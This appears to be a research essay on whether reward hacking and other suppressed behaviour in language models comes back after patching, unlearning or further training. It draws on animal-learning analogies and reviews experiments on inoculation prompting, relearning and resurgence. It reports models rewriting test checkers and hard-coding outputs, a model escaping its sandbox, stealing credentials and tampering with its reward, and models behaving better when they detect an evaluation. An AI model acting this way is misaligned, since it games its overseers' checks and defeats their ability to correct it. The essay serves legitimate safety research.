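Developers can also try to limit what a model learns from bad training by changing the prompt. In inoculation prompting, they tell the model during training that the unwanted behavior is requested or allowed, then drop the instruction afterwards. If the instruction already makes the bad answers likely, training doesn't have to change the model's general habits as much. Suppose every training answer is in Spanish and in capital letters. If the training prompt says that the model always speaks Spanish, the model learns to write in capitals but still answers in English once that instruction is dropped.

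*Countdown-Code* applied this to reward hacking. The model has to combine a few numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target, and it can edit the file that checks its answer. During training, the researchers told the model in the prompt that it could make the check succeed every time. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B used the loophole in nearly 100% of attempts. When the researchers removed this information from the prompt, both models almost stopped hacking, although they could still edit the file.

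Both measurements used the same weights and the same loophole, so a model's hacking rate can be close to zero or close to 100% depending on a few lines of text. The paper describes the behavior as "prompt-conditioned rather than deeply internalized", which is good news if nothing like those lines appears in the model's prompts during deployment. But a model without this training might also exploit a loophole that the prompt points out, so an unknown part of the high rate may not come from training, and that part isn't evidence of a suppressed behavior.

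Dubiński and colleagues tested which prompts can bring the behavior back. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the inoculating system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". This prevented emergent misalignment when they tested the model without a system prompt, but misaligned answers returned under harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". They were especially common under a prompt that encouraged politically incorrect remarks. The harmless prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a copy fine-tuned on secure code. The secure-code copy is a good equivalent of a control never trained on the unwanted behavior, because it had practiced the same coding tasks.

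Another experiment trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions and answers that matched the biography of Adolf Hitler, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. The 90 questions all asked for the answer in an unusual format. When asked to give its name in that format, the model said it was Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculation with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" nearly eliminated this in nine of ten runs, but the rate rose to almost 100% when the same prompt was used at test time. The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back, despite meaning the opposite.

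The effect of the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" varied from 0% to 90% between training runs. The prompt also raised the rate from 31% to 69% in models without inoculation, so inoculation doesn't explain all of the effect. With a more specific inoculation prompt, about answering like a well-known person from the 20th century, the persona reappeared only under the prompt itself or close paraphrases. The range of prompts that bring back a behavior evidently depends on details of wording that a developer would struggle to predict.

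Inoculation may work better in reinforcement learning than in these experiments. The model then learns from its own outputs, and it usually writes out its reasoning before answering. Dubiński and colleagues tested both conditions with deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions:

- GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the original inoculation prompt 21.6% of the time after training on another model's answers, and 11.6% after training on its own.
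- In DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 18.4% after training on answers written without reasoning. It was 3.1% after training on answers that included their reasoning, and 6.3% when the researchers removed the reasoning from those same answers.

Learning from its own outputs did not help every model. It did not substantially reduce conditional misalignment in Qwen3-32B, for example. But MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in their reinforcement learning runs, and Anthropic has begun using inoculation in training Claude.

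Some of inoculation's apparent success may come from the instruction's constant presence in training rather than its meaning. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* argues that a model can tie its behavior to any fixed pattern in the training data, such as a constant system prompt or a particular format. Removing the instruction for the test also removes the pattern, so the bad behavior may disappear too. The size of this effect seems to vary greatly with the setup. Rephrasing the instruction across examples can make the pattern less constant, but it often also weakens the suppression of the unwanted behavior.

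In a patched environment, the cue could therefore be something nobody intended as an instruction. A model may have practiced a hack under one fixed prompt, then learned to do the task honestly under a slightly different one, because the developers rewrote the task description when they closed the loophole.

### When clean examples strengthen a cue

Examples of good behavior can even help a model learn when to misbehave. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on low-stakes tasks in which the assistant games the stated criterion. In each of these bad examples, they used an inoculation prompt to tell the model that the only goal was to pass the grading script. The clean examples were the model's own earlier answers to similar tasks, under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". Each training set had 970 examples in total.

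After training on bad examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under the inoculation prompt, not much more than the untrained model's 4.3%. When only 20% of the examples were bad (about 194 instead of 970), the rate rose to 15.7%. Under the ordinary assistant prompt, the rate stayed at 4.5%. Under a similar prompt that had not appeared in training, it was 9.5%, compared with 5.0% for the untrained model. Clarke and colleagues report each run at its highest point during training, so the final rates may have been somewhat lower.

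They explain the result as a problem of telling two causes apart. In the bad examples, the type of task and the cue always occur together, and the model mostly associates the behavior with the task. Clean examples contain the same type of task without the cue or the behavior, which leaves the cue as the better predictor. In their simplified model, the share of the behavior that appears when the cue is present is

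L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p is the number of bad examples, n_c the number of clean ones, and q how closely the clean tasks match the bad ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists learning about the task and the cue. Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 bad examples and no clean ones, L is then about 0.03. Adding 5,000 perfectly matched clean examples raises it to 0.63, and 100,000 raise it to 0.76. If the clean examples are unrelated, it stays at 0.03 however many there are.

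The experiments broadly support this account. The misalignment rate under the inoculation prompt was 15.7% with the matched clean answers, 9.7% with general instructions in their place, and 6.0% with math word problems. A separate experiment tested whether the cue was necessary. A version of Qwen3-8B with orders to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael, and the researchers trained the original model on them. The trained model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists written for other users without those orders to the training data, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time. Removing the names from the prompts eliminated the effect in all nine versions of the experiment they tried.

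Examples of honest work in a patched environment match the original environment about as closely as clean examples can, because the tasks, tools and format are nearly unchanged. If the model can still recognize an unpatched environment, the contrast could teach it where hacking is rewarded.

The order of training should make a large difference. Clarke and colleagues compare their explanation with the Rescorla-Wagner rule, in which cues share the credit for an outcome. Suppose bad training has tied 97% of the behavior to the task and 3% to the cue. If the bad examples then stop, clean examples reduce the task's share to zero and leave the cue's 3% untouched. But if bad examples continue alongside the clean ones, they keep restoring the lost part of the association, and some of it goes to the cue each time, until the cue accounts for nearly all of the behavior.

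The results of Dubiński and colleagues fit this prediction. GPT-4o's cued rate was above 22% after training on insecure code mixed with benign chat, but only 0.41% when the benign chat came after the code. The comparison is rough, since the chat was not closely matched to the code and the amounts of data may have differed. Still, it suggests that a complete patch is much safer than a partial one, where the model does honest work in repaired environments while others still reward the hack. Partial patches are also the norm. Zarov and colleagues, for example, had to merge hundreds of fixes one after another while training Avalon-M1.

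Clarke and colleagues built their bad examples deliberately and tested only one image classifier and two small language models. None of these models learned by trial and error, so the danger of a partial patch is still a prediction.

### Models that learned from reward

Reward hacking itself can spread to new contexts without any special cue. In *Countdown-Code*, models learned to hack an arithmetic game, first from a few examples and then through reinforcement learning. They then also cheated on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. The share of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's solutions that cheated, among those that passed the visible tests, rose from 4% to 41%. In the game, the models had mostly learned to rewrite the checker, but on HumanEval they wrote the expected outputs directly into their code, so they had transferred something more general than a single trick.

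Penalizing the hack during training reduced this spread. The original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on HumanEval 3% of the time. After training, the rate was 38% without a penalty and 15% with the strictest one, so that penalty prevented about two thirds of the increase. A penalty is closer to a patch than a changed prompt is, but here it applied from the start of reinforcement learning. The penalized model had already seen hacks in its fine-tuning examples, but it had never practiced them at a high rate without a penalty.

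Whether a model uses what it has learned can also depend on the prompt. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers fine-tuned Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B on examples of exploits, then tested them on 13 new types. When the prompt told them to look for exploits, both models found about 35%. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the cases, while Qwen's rate fell below 5%. An evaluation that never mentions exploits would miss most of those Qwen can find, although an ability that appears only on request is less concerning than one the model uses unprompted.

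Qi and colleagues ran the largest experiment of this kind, with 80 hackable environments. Their model, Hacker-Opus, is named for its size class, which it shares with Anthropic's Claude Opus models. In a simulated security test, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside infrastructure to get an answer key. It would also tamper with its own reward function and give advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Its written reasoning expressed a strong desire for a high score. But it appeared aligned in evaluations that had no clear grader and offered no reward for misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation or research sabotage.

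The grader plays a different role from the fish in the recipe experiment. Mentioning the sea doesn't make a harmful answer more useful, so it can only work as a learned cue. The presence of a grader means that reward is available, which gives a reward-seeking model a reason to behave differently. Qi and colleagues favor this explanation and describe Hacker-Opus as a model that seeks reward within the current task.

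Such a model would be hard to fix by patching. It would stop using a loophole once that no longer earned reward, even if it still sought reward as much as before, and it might try the next loophole it found. The low hacking rate after the patch would then be a simple form of suppression. However, Hacker-Opus did not go through a patch. Its behavior shows that a model can depend strongly on context from the start, but not whether a long period of honest work in repaired environments would weaken its pursuit of reward.

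Other attempts to produce broad misalignment through reward hacking have had mixed results. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* found severe misalignment in some evaluations of open models but little in others. When training included a KL penalty, which discourages drifting too far from the original model, the trained model hacked while writing in its reasoning that it was solving the problem. Training without the penalty produced more emergent misalignment.

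Yudelson and Ivanov found essentially no broad misalignment. They suggest that their models may have learned to misbehave only narrowly, because almost all the training environments were software engineering tasks. One reader responded that this could be conditional misalignment, and asked whether they had tested the models in coding-like contexts or with the training prompts. The question is fair, because the standard questions missed nearly all the misalignment in the insecure-code experiments, but conditional misalignment in these models is only a possibility until someone tests for it.

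### When the test is the context

If most of a model's corrective training takes place in artificial scenarios with an obvious evaluator, the model may also learn to behave better when a situation looks like an evaluation than when it doesn't. Tests would then correspond to the rat's extinction chamber, and real use to the new chamber where the behavior returns. Repeating the same kind of test would only confirm that the behavior is absent in such tests.

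How a model interprets its situation can clearly affect its behavior, though not always in this direction. In the security incidents Anthropic investigated, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems while insisting they were simulated. That model behaved more recklessly when it believed it was in a test. The audits before its release had underestimated the specific problems seen in the incidents, such as biased reasoning and a willingness to probe boundaries, and it later did unusually badly on evaluations aimed at them. As with the coding cue, the tests that worked best recreated the situation in which the problem had appeared.

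Recreating the situation that triggers a behavior is difficult when nobody knows the cue. It is easier when developers have patched a known loophole, because they still have the old environment. They can reopen the loophole and run the patched model there with the original prompt, tools and file layout, so that nothing in the model's input distinguishes the test from earlier training.

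## Does further training bring the behavior back?

A model that stopped hacking after its environment was patched may start again during later training. Developers usually keep training a model after they fix a loophole, and this changes the same weights that training in the patched environment changed. If later training reversed those changes, the hacking could return even if it were not rewarded. This would be the closest equivalent in models to spontaneous recovery in animals. If a later environment contained a similar loophole, the model might also learn to exploit it faster than it did the first time.

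A pause doesn't change stored weights, and it doesn't seem to matter for shorter-lived machine memory either. *Attention as Conditioning* (2025) tested for spontaneous recovery, the return of an extinguished response after a delay, in the running memory that simplified transformers build up as they process input. No version showed it. One two-layer model appeared to recover about 8% of the response, but only when the analysis left out necessary controls.

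### How unrelated training can restore old learning

Small neural networks can recover forgotten material while they learn something else. In *Unicycling Helps Your French*, Harvey and Stone (1996) trained a network with 100 hidden units to associate 100 pairs of binary patterns. They then trained it on five new pairs, which made it forget some of the original associations, and then on another five, while testing it on the original 100. They repeated this 380 times with different combinations of new pairs. After one pass through the second set of new pairs, performance on the original task had improved in 63.4% of the runs. By the fifth pass, it was better than before training on that set in fewer than half of the runs.

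Harvey and Stone explain the effect geometrically, treating a network's weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Let A be the point where the network performs the original task perfectly. Forgetting moves the weights to a point B, at distance r from A, and training on a new task then moves them toward a point C. If the line from B to C passes through the sphere of radius r around A, the weights at first move closer to A, and the network gets better at the original task for a while.

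Let φ be the angle at A between the directions of B and C. The line misses the sphere only if

cos φ ≥ r / d.

In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so cos φ is close to zero and the line almost always enters the sphere. If d is about ten times r, the line misses the sphere 47% of the time in two dimensions but about 0.1% in a thousand dimensions.

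This makes some recovery very likely, but it can still be tiny. Harvey and Stone counted how many runs improved without reporting by how much. If the two directions are exactly perpendicular, the shortest distance between the weights and A is

r / √(1 + r²/d²).

When d is ten times r, the weights get at most 0.5% closer to A, and after covering 2% of the way to C they are farther from A than when they started. When d equals r, they get up to 29% closer. Unrelated training should therefore restore much of the old behavior only if the new task needs a fairly small change to the old weights.

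The argument also depends on the assumption that forgetting moves the weights in a random direction. When Harvey and Stone added random noise to the weights instead of training on new pairs, 65.3% of the runs improved after the first pass, and the share stayed above half for all 50 passes. Patched training is more like their first experiment, in which learning something else caused the forgetting and the recovery was brief.

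Stone later worked with Peter Jupp on a similar effect, which they call free-lunch learning. A network learns two sets of items, partly forgets both, and relearns only one, yet its performance on the other improves too. *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours* describes the same effect in people. Participants learned the letter positions on an unusual keyboard. After a period of forgetting, they relearned some of the positions, which helped them remember the rest.

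The effect arises in networks because every weight contributes to many items. Suppose random noise disturbs a simple linear network with 100 weights. Relearning 50 items removes the part of the noise that affected those items, which on average halves the squared error on the others. In a network with a million weights, relearning 50 items would reduce that error by only 0.005%. *Free-Lunch Learning* proves that the effect becomes more likely as the number of weights grows, but the improvement can still be small, as in the sphere example.

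The result depends heavily on how the network forgot. Stone and Jupp (2008), in *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, prove that the effect reverses if all the weights shrink toward zero. Shrinking makes every answer too small by the same proportion. Relearning half the items then makes changes that are correct for those items but act as noise on the others. In simulations with 100 weights and two sets of 50 items, relearning one set made performance on the other worse, and the damage grew with the amount of shrinkage.

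Patched training makes hacking less likely in particular situations and strengthens honest answers, rather than adding random noise or simply shrinking the weights, so we can't use these theorems to predict whether later training will revive a hack. They do show that a behavior can in principle recover without any new reward, and that recovery doesn't require a separate memory of the kind animals may have.

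### General text after unlearning

Most of the evidence from language models comes from research on unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge or behavior from a model, such as private information or knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Developers typically choose a forget set, which represents what to remove, and a retain set, which represents what to keep. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "true forgetting" for producing a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. None of the families of methods it reviews achieves this.

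In 2024, Hu et al. and Łucki et al. showed that light fine-tuning could bring back what a model had apparently lost through unlearning. In some cases ten examples were enough, even if they were unrelated to the removed material.

McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, ran a similar test on Zephyr-7B, an open chat model. They measured hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions from a benchmark called WMDP, where guessing scores about 25%. The original model scored 64.3% on the biology questions. Each of three unlearning methods brought this down to about 30%:

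- RMU, which pushes the model's internal activity on the forget set toward a random direction
- ELM, which steers the model toward harmless replies
- K-FADE, their own method, which looks for changes to the weights that affect the forget set while altering other outputs as little as possible

Each model then received 200 steps of fine-tuning, with eight passages per step. Training on Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, returned the RMU and ELM models to the original biology score. K-FADE's effect held up best against training on Wikitext, but most of it disappeared after training on harmless biology papers.

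The 1,600 passages of encyclopedia text probably could not have taught the models so much specialized biology. The knowledge must have still been in the weights, and the unlearning had only kept the models from using it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which had never learned such material, did not gain it from Wikipedia text.

Free-lunch learning may explain this. The original weights worked well for both general text and hazardous biology. If unlearning moved them away from their original values and slightly damaged the model's handling of general text, retraining on general text would move them partly back and restore some of the biology as well. The differences between the methods fit this explanation. On ordinary instructions, K-FADE changed the model's outputs 40% less than RMU did, and ELM changed them the most, so K-FADE left less general damage to repair. Three methods are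 too few to confirm the explanation, and McKinney and colleagues did not test it.

If this is right, a patch that harms a model's other skills is riskier than one that doesn't, because developers will probably retrain those skills and hacking could return with them.

A developer who keeps control of the weights also has a remedy that takes little compute. McKinney and colleagues saved the difference between the weights before and after unlearning, then added it again to the fine-tuned models. This lowered the hazardous-knowledge score even in models that had been trained on part of the forget set, and it worked best with K-FADE.

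Further training on background text doesn't always restore what a model has lost. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a tiny network of 810,496 parameters on character-level text that contained a secret sentence. The network learned to complete the sentence with near certainty. They edited the weights to suppress it, then trained the network for 50 more steps on background text without the secret. The probability of the secret stayed below 0.26%. In a control with random starting weights, the probability stayed below 1.6%.

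The two results come from very different experiments. Zephyr-7B had learned its biology from a huge range of text, while the tiny network had learned one arbitrary sentence, so background text had much less in common with what the network needed to recover. The learning may differ too. Rupa and Andy trained a probe to recognize text that Pythia-70M, a small language model, had memorized in its original training, but the probe performed at chance on a string they had added later by fine-tuning. A hack that a model learns late in reinforcement learning might resemble the added string more than the biology, although neither the string nor the biology is a learned way of acting.

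### Savings and the need for a control

When training does include the removed behavior, the useful measure is speed. Rapid reacquisition in animals has a simple numerical form, known as savings:

savings = 1 − (steps to relearn) / (steps to learn originally).

Suppose a model originally needed 200 training steps to reach a hacking rate of 50%. The developers patch the environment, continue training, and later reopen the loophole. The model now reaches 50% after 50 steps, so the savings are 1 − 50/200, or 75%.

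The hack's survival may explain only part of these savings, because the patched model has also had much more practice at coding and using its tools, which could help it find any exploit. Suppose a control model with the same practice but no history of hacking reaches 50% after 80 steps, 60% fewer than the original model needed. General practice can then account for 120 of the 150 steps that the patched model saved, leaving only 30 for its history of hacking. Compared with the control, the patched model's savings are 1 − 50/80, or 37.5%.

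Savings can also be negative when a behavior has survived. In the earlier invented example of a recognizable patch, savings were −150% in the patched environment, even though the model still hacked half the time in the original environment.

The figure also depends on the performance level at which the count stops. *Stimulus-to-Stimulus Learning in RNNs with Cortical Inductive Biases* (2024) describes a recurrent network that learned to associate one stimulus with another. The association disappeared quickly during extinction. The network at first relearned it faster than it had originally learned it, but this advantage faded as training continued. Comparing the full learning curves is safer, because a test that stopped early would have shown large savings, while a longer one might have shown almost none.

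### Relearning part of the removed material

Rupa and Andy also trained their tiny network directly on the secret, and counted the steps until it gave the secret a probability above 90%:

| Part of the network edited | Steps to recovery |
|---|---|
| Value matrix, part of the attention mechanism | 1 |
| Feedforward block | 3 |
| Both | 3 |
| Embedding, which represents the input characters | 2 |
| None | 2 |

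The edits clearly gave no protection against someone who already has the secret, but it is harder to tell whether the network had kept it. Even the unedited network, which knew the secret from the start, took two steps to recover it, so differences of a step or two mean very little. The experiment doesn't include step counts for the original learning or for a never-trained network trained directly on the secret, so there is no way to calculate how many steps the earlier training saved. Any network that already handles similar text may learn a single short sentence quickly.

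The network's internal activity provides a better argument that the behavior survives. Rupa and Andy took a version of the network that had memorized nine sequences and used an editing method called MEMIT to lower the probability of recall from 97.8% to less than 0.01%. A probe could still tell memorized sequences from similar ones with perfect accuracy, including sequences it had not been trained on. This shows that a trace of the memorization remained, but not that the trace would speed up relearning. In another experiment, on Pythia-70M, removing the direction that the probe relied on barely affected the model's ability to recite memorized text, so the trace a probe detects can evidently be separate from the mechanism that produces the behavior.

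Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) include the missing control in *Spectral Unlearning*. They used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors, which no model could have learned elsewhere. One copy of a small Llama 3.2 model learned the whole set and then unlearned 10% of it. The control copy learned only the other 90%. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on a tenth of the removed questions and measured how easily a short opening prompted the rest of a removed answer.

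The control, trained only on the retained data, revealed little of the removed material throughout the fine-tuning. Models that had unlearned the material with RMU and a standard optimizer began producing much more of it, so the small sample was bringing back answers they already had. Models that had used negative preference optimization (NPO), which lowers the probability of the removed answers while limiting how far the model drifts, recovered the least. When Choi and colleagues combined NPO with their spectral updates, which adjust each weight matrix as a whole instead of each weight separately, the model stayed close to the control.

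Ordinary tests had hardly distinguished these models. With 10% of the data removed, the overall scores for RMU and NPO differed by no more than 0.02 between the standard and spectral versions, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a developer who looked only at these scores would have had little reason to prefer either version. The relearning result also shows that further training doesn't always reveal a suppressed memory, since the best version behaved much like a model that had never learned the answers. However, this comparison covers only a short attempt at relearning, and the removed material was a small set of facts learned by fine-tuning.

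Another way to separate recovery from new learning is to train on some of the removed facts and test on others. Deeb and Roger introduced this test in 2024 and found that models could recover more than 88% of their original accuracy after unlearning with leading methods. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, applied the test to Llama-3.1-8B. They first made the model unlearn a set of facts, then retrained it on 80% of them and tested it on the other 20%. They chose the two parts to share as little information as possible.

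The table compares RMU with a combined method that disrupts the outputs of the model's feedforward layers and avoids directions in the internal activity that many examples share. Two of the three sets cover hazardous knowledge, and the third has questions about the dates of twentieth-century events.

| Set and method | Original accuracy | After unlearning | After retraining on other facts | Share of the loss regained |
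|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 90% |
| Cybersecurity, combined | 57.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% | 18% |
| Biology, RMU | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 62% |
| Biology, combined | 64.0% | 22.8% | 26.4% | 9% |
| Dates, RMU | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% | 88% |
| Dates, combined | 68.4% | 25.9% | 30.9% | 12% |

The RMU results look like free-lunch learning on a large scale. Knowing the date of one event is almost no help in predicting the date of another, so the retraining could hardly have taught the model the test answers. Some of the improvement could come from practice with the type of question, and a never-trained control would show how much. The small gains under the combined method suggest that such practice doesn't account for most of RMU's recovery.

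Xiao and colleagues explain the recovery by looking at how the model's internal activity varies across the forget set. A few directions account for most of the variation, and many facts share them. Standard unlearning mainly changes the activity along these directions, which makes the model worse at all the facts at once. Retraining on some of the facts reverses the shared change and so restores the rest. In a simplified model, the share of the change that retraining reverses along direction k is roughly

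1 − exp(−cσₖ²T),

where σₖ² is the variance along that direction, T the number of retraining steps, and c a constant. By the time retraining has reversed 90% of the change along one direction, it has reversed only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. The combined method therefore tries to make its changes along the directions with low variance.

Rewarding a patched model for one new exploit could also bring back many of its old hacks. This could happen if the patched training weakened a general readiness to look for exploits, which the new reward then restored. If the model instead unlearned each hack separately, relearning one should do little to bring back the others. We can't tell from the unlearning results which is closer to the truth, but researchers could test it the same way, by retraining a model on some hacks and checking whether others return.

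### Toxic language and safety training

Experiments on unwanted behavior are more relevant to patches than experiments on facts, because habits may not respond to training the way facts do. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) trained language models to stop producing toxic text, then tried to undo the result by fine-tuning them on either 10 toxic examples or 1,000 benign ones. An automated tool scored, from 0 to 1, how toxic people would be likely to find the models' continuations of a separate set of prompts.

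| Model and method | Original | After detoxification | After 10 toxic examples | After 1,000 benign examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, DPO | 0.513 | 0.224 | 0.357 | 0.237 |
| GPT-2 Medium, circuit breaking | 0.513 | 0.332 | 0.678 | 0.314 |
| GPT-2 Medium, REPO | 0.513 | 0.206 | 0.294 | 0.207 |
| Gemma 2B, DPO | 0.486 | 0.244 | 0.304 | 0.304 |
| Gemma 2B, REPO | 0.486 | 0.215 | 0.257 | 0.216 |

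DPO (direct preference optimization) trains a model to favor a benign continuation over a toxic one. Like a reward, it depends only on the model's outputs, so it is the closest of these methods to training in a patched environment. REPO, which Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues propose, is also designed to make the model's internal activity on toxic text indistinguishable from its activity on benign text.

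Training on ten toxic examples restored nearly half of the toxicity that DPO had removed from GPT-2 Medium, and 29% of what REPO had removed. The 1,000 benign examples restored less than 5% with either method. In Gemma 2B, however, benign examples restored about a quarter of the toxicity that DPO had removed, as much as the toxic examples did. Unrelated training can therefore bring back behaviors and not only facts, but the effect here was much smaller than that of training on Wikitext, which fully restored hazardous knowledge.

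The circuit-breaking result for GPT-2 Medium shows why rapid relearning doesn't prove that the original behavior survived. After training on ten toxic examples, the model was more toxic than it had been before detoxification. At least some of that toxicity must be new, and the same examples might also have made a never-toxic model toxic.

Another of their tests avoids this problem because it doesn't retrain the model. They compared the internal activity of the original and detoxified models on toxic text, then removed the average difference while the detoxified model was generating text. In GPT-2 Medium, this restored about a third of the lost toxicity under both DPO and REPO. The weights stayed the same, so the model must still have been able to produce that toxicity. In Gemma 2B, the same procedure had almost no effect with either method, so the test gave quite different results in two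 fairly small models.

Most chat models first learn from text and are then trained to refuse harmful requests they might otherwise have answered. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that later fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even if the user doesn't intend it to. Refusal training resembles a patch more closely than deleting a fact does, since it replaces the unwanted response with a better one and not just with a wrong answer. But fine-tuning can also teach a model to comply with requests in general, so harmful compliance afterwards might be partly learned from the fine-tuning.

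### From unlearning to patched environments

The results from knowledge unlearning probably overstate how easily an ordinary training run would revive a hack. In most relearning tests, researchers choose examples of the removed material and train the model to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning, the model has to come up with the exploit itself, which may take many steps if training in the patched environment has made attempts rare. Training on unrelated tasks doesn't reward the hack, so such training can revive the behavior only through side effects on the shared weights.

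Training after a patch also usually lasts longer than unlearning, and it rewards the model for solving tasks honestly. K-FADE removed hazardous biology knowledge in four large weight updates, using about 10,000 passages, while a developer might train for thousands of steps after a patch. The longer training could move the weights much farther from those of the hacking model than brief unlearning does. But little of this movement may affect the hack once the model has stopped attempting it.

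In other respects, a hack may be easier to bring back than a fact. A model can't work out an arbitrary date from general ability, but a capable one could rediscover how to overwrite tests. It would therefore still be dangerous even if training had erased everything it once learned about the hack.

A fairly direct experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would let a model learn several exploits, such as overwriting tests, reading leaked answers and faking the program that runs the tests. They would patch all of them and continue training, then reopen one and let the model relearn it. Before rewarding the model for any of the others, they would check whether those had returned too. A control model would practice the same tasks without ever hacking, then learn the same single exploit. The control is needed because learning one hack can encourage others even in a model that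 has never hacked before, as it did in the *Countdown-Code* experiments. If the other exploits appeared more often in the patched model than in the control, the difference would come from what the patched training had failed to remove.

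## Does the behavior return when honest work stops paying?

After a patch, training keeps a model honest by rewarding honest work. That reward can stop if the tasks become too hard, a grader breaks, or the patch removes something that an honest solution needs. When a replacement behavior is no longer rewarded, animals often return to the behavior it replaced, an effect called resurgence.

### Resurgence in rats

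Shahan, Hiltz and colleagues (2025), in *Contingency discrimination training and resurgence*, studied this in 49 rats. The rats first learned to press a lever for food, which became available after unpredictable waits averaging 10 seconds. By the end of 25 half-hour sessions, they were pressing about 47 times a minute. The experimenters then stopped the food for this lever and added a new lever that produced food on the same schedule. Over the next 13 sessions, the rats switched to the new lever and pressed the old one less and less. Finally, for seven sessions, both levers stayed in the chamber but neither produced food.

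Ten of the rats had earned food from the new lever in all 13 sessions. In their first session without any food, they pressed the old lever much more than the day before, and the pressing then declined over the remaining sessions. The old lever had already given no food for 13 sessions, so the only change was that the new lever had stopped giving food.

*Context change explains resurgence after the extinction of operant behavior* (Trask, Schepers and Bouton, 2015) describes one of the earliest demonstrations of resurgence, published by Leitenberg and colleagues in 1970. In that study, the old behavior did not return after plain extinction, when the animals had no replacement to lose. Leitenberg's group suggested that the replacement keeps animals too busy to learn that the old response is no longer rewarded. This would closely parallel a patched model that has stopped attempting a hack. But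 Trask and colleagues point to rats that pressed the old lever an average of 597 times without reward in a single session and still showed strong resurgence later, so too few failed attempts can't be the whole explanation.

### Resurgence as a choice between payoffs

Shahan and Craig proposed in 2017 that resurgence follows from the way animals ordinarily choose between options. The value of a lever is a weighted average of what it has paid,

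V = Σ wₓRₓ,

where Rₓ is the reward rate in past session x, and the weight wₓ is larger for recent sessions. For a session t sessions back, the weight is proportional to 1/tᶜ. If we leave out some terms for signals that a later version includes, the rate of pressing the old lever is

B = k·V_old / (V_old + V_new + 1/A),

where k converts values into presses per minute and A is a measure of motivation that grows with the total value of the two levers.

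To see how this produces resurgence, suppose c is 2 and each lever gave equal rewards while it worked. After 25 sessions with the old lever and 13 with the new one, the old lever accounts for 3% of the total value. After one session without food, the new lever loses 63% of its value because the most recent session counts most. The old lever loses only 9% because its rewards were already many sessions old. Its share of the total therefore rises to 7%, and then to 11% after another session without food. As these sessions add up, the rat's motivation falls and it stops pressing both levers.

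Relative reward doesn't fully explain resurgence. Another group of rats alternated between sessions in which the new lever delivered food and equally long sessions in which neither lever did. In the final test, their pressing on the old lever didn't increase significantly. Shahan and colleagues think these rats had learned that when the new lever stops delivering food, the old one doesn't deliver any either. Trask and colleagues think resurgence happens mainly because of what the presence or absence of food signals. In their view, the food is part of the context in which the rat learned to leave the old lever alone, so resurgence is a form of renewal.

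### The return to hacking in Wu and Tang's models

A language model usually doesn't see its training reward. If honest work stops being rewarded, that can still change how training adjusts the model's weights, or the model can notice during a task that its honest attempts are failing.

If the loophole is closed, losing the reward for honest work has little effect on training by itself, because a GRPO group whose answers all earn the same reward gives no training signal. The danger arises when an exploit still works. Suppose one of sixteen answers hacks successfully for 3.5 points, eight solve the problem honestly for the same reward, and the other seven earn 0.5. The hack has an advantage of +0.9. If the honest solutions all fail and earn 0.5 as well, its advantage rises to +3.9, so training reinforces the same hack more than four times as strongly.

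This arithmetic fits the return to hacking that Wu and Tang saw in their two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard LeetCode problems. They chose models from just before reinforcement learning on checkable tasks became standard, so that earlier training of this kind would not influence the results. Each training step used 256 answers. Both models went through the same three phases, and did so again with each of five random seeds:

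| Steps | What the models did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to about 10 | Rewrote the test function, but with real checks in it | Their own solutions mostly failed the rewritten tests |
| About 10 to 25 | Tried to solve the problems honestly | Few correct solutions |
| From about 25 | Replaced the tests with print statements | Nearly certain reward, and hacking took over |

Wu and Tang suggest that the models found the better hack because they had learned more about what a passing output looks like during the honest phase. But chance alone may explain it. With 256 answers per step, a few print-statement rewrites were likely to appear eventually, and training would have reinforced them quickly.

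Wu and Tang tested whether a shortage of honest reward caused the return to hacking. They first replaced the hard problems with easy ones. Phi-4-mini kept solving problems honestly and never went back to hacking, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, did go back. They then capped the number of correct answers that could contribute to each update at 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10. In both models, lower caps led to a shorter honest phase and an earlier return to hacking. The caps are better evidence than the change of problems because they reduce the influence of honest success without making the tasks harder.

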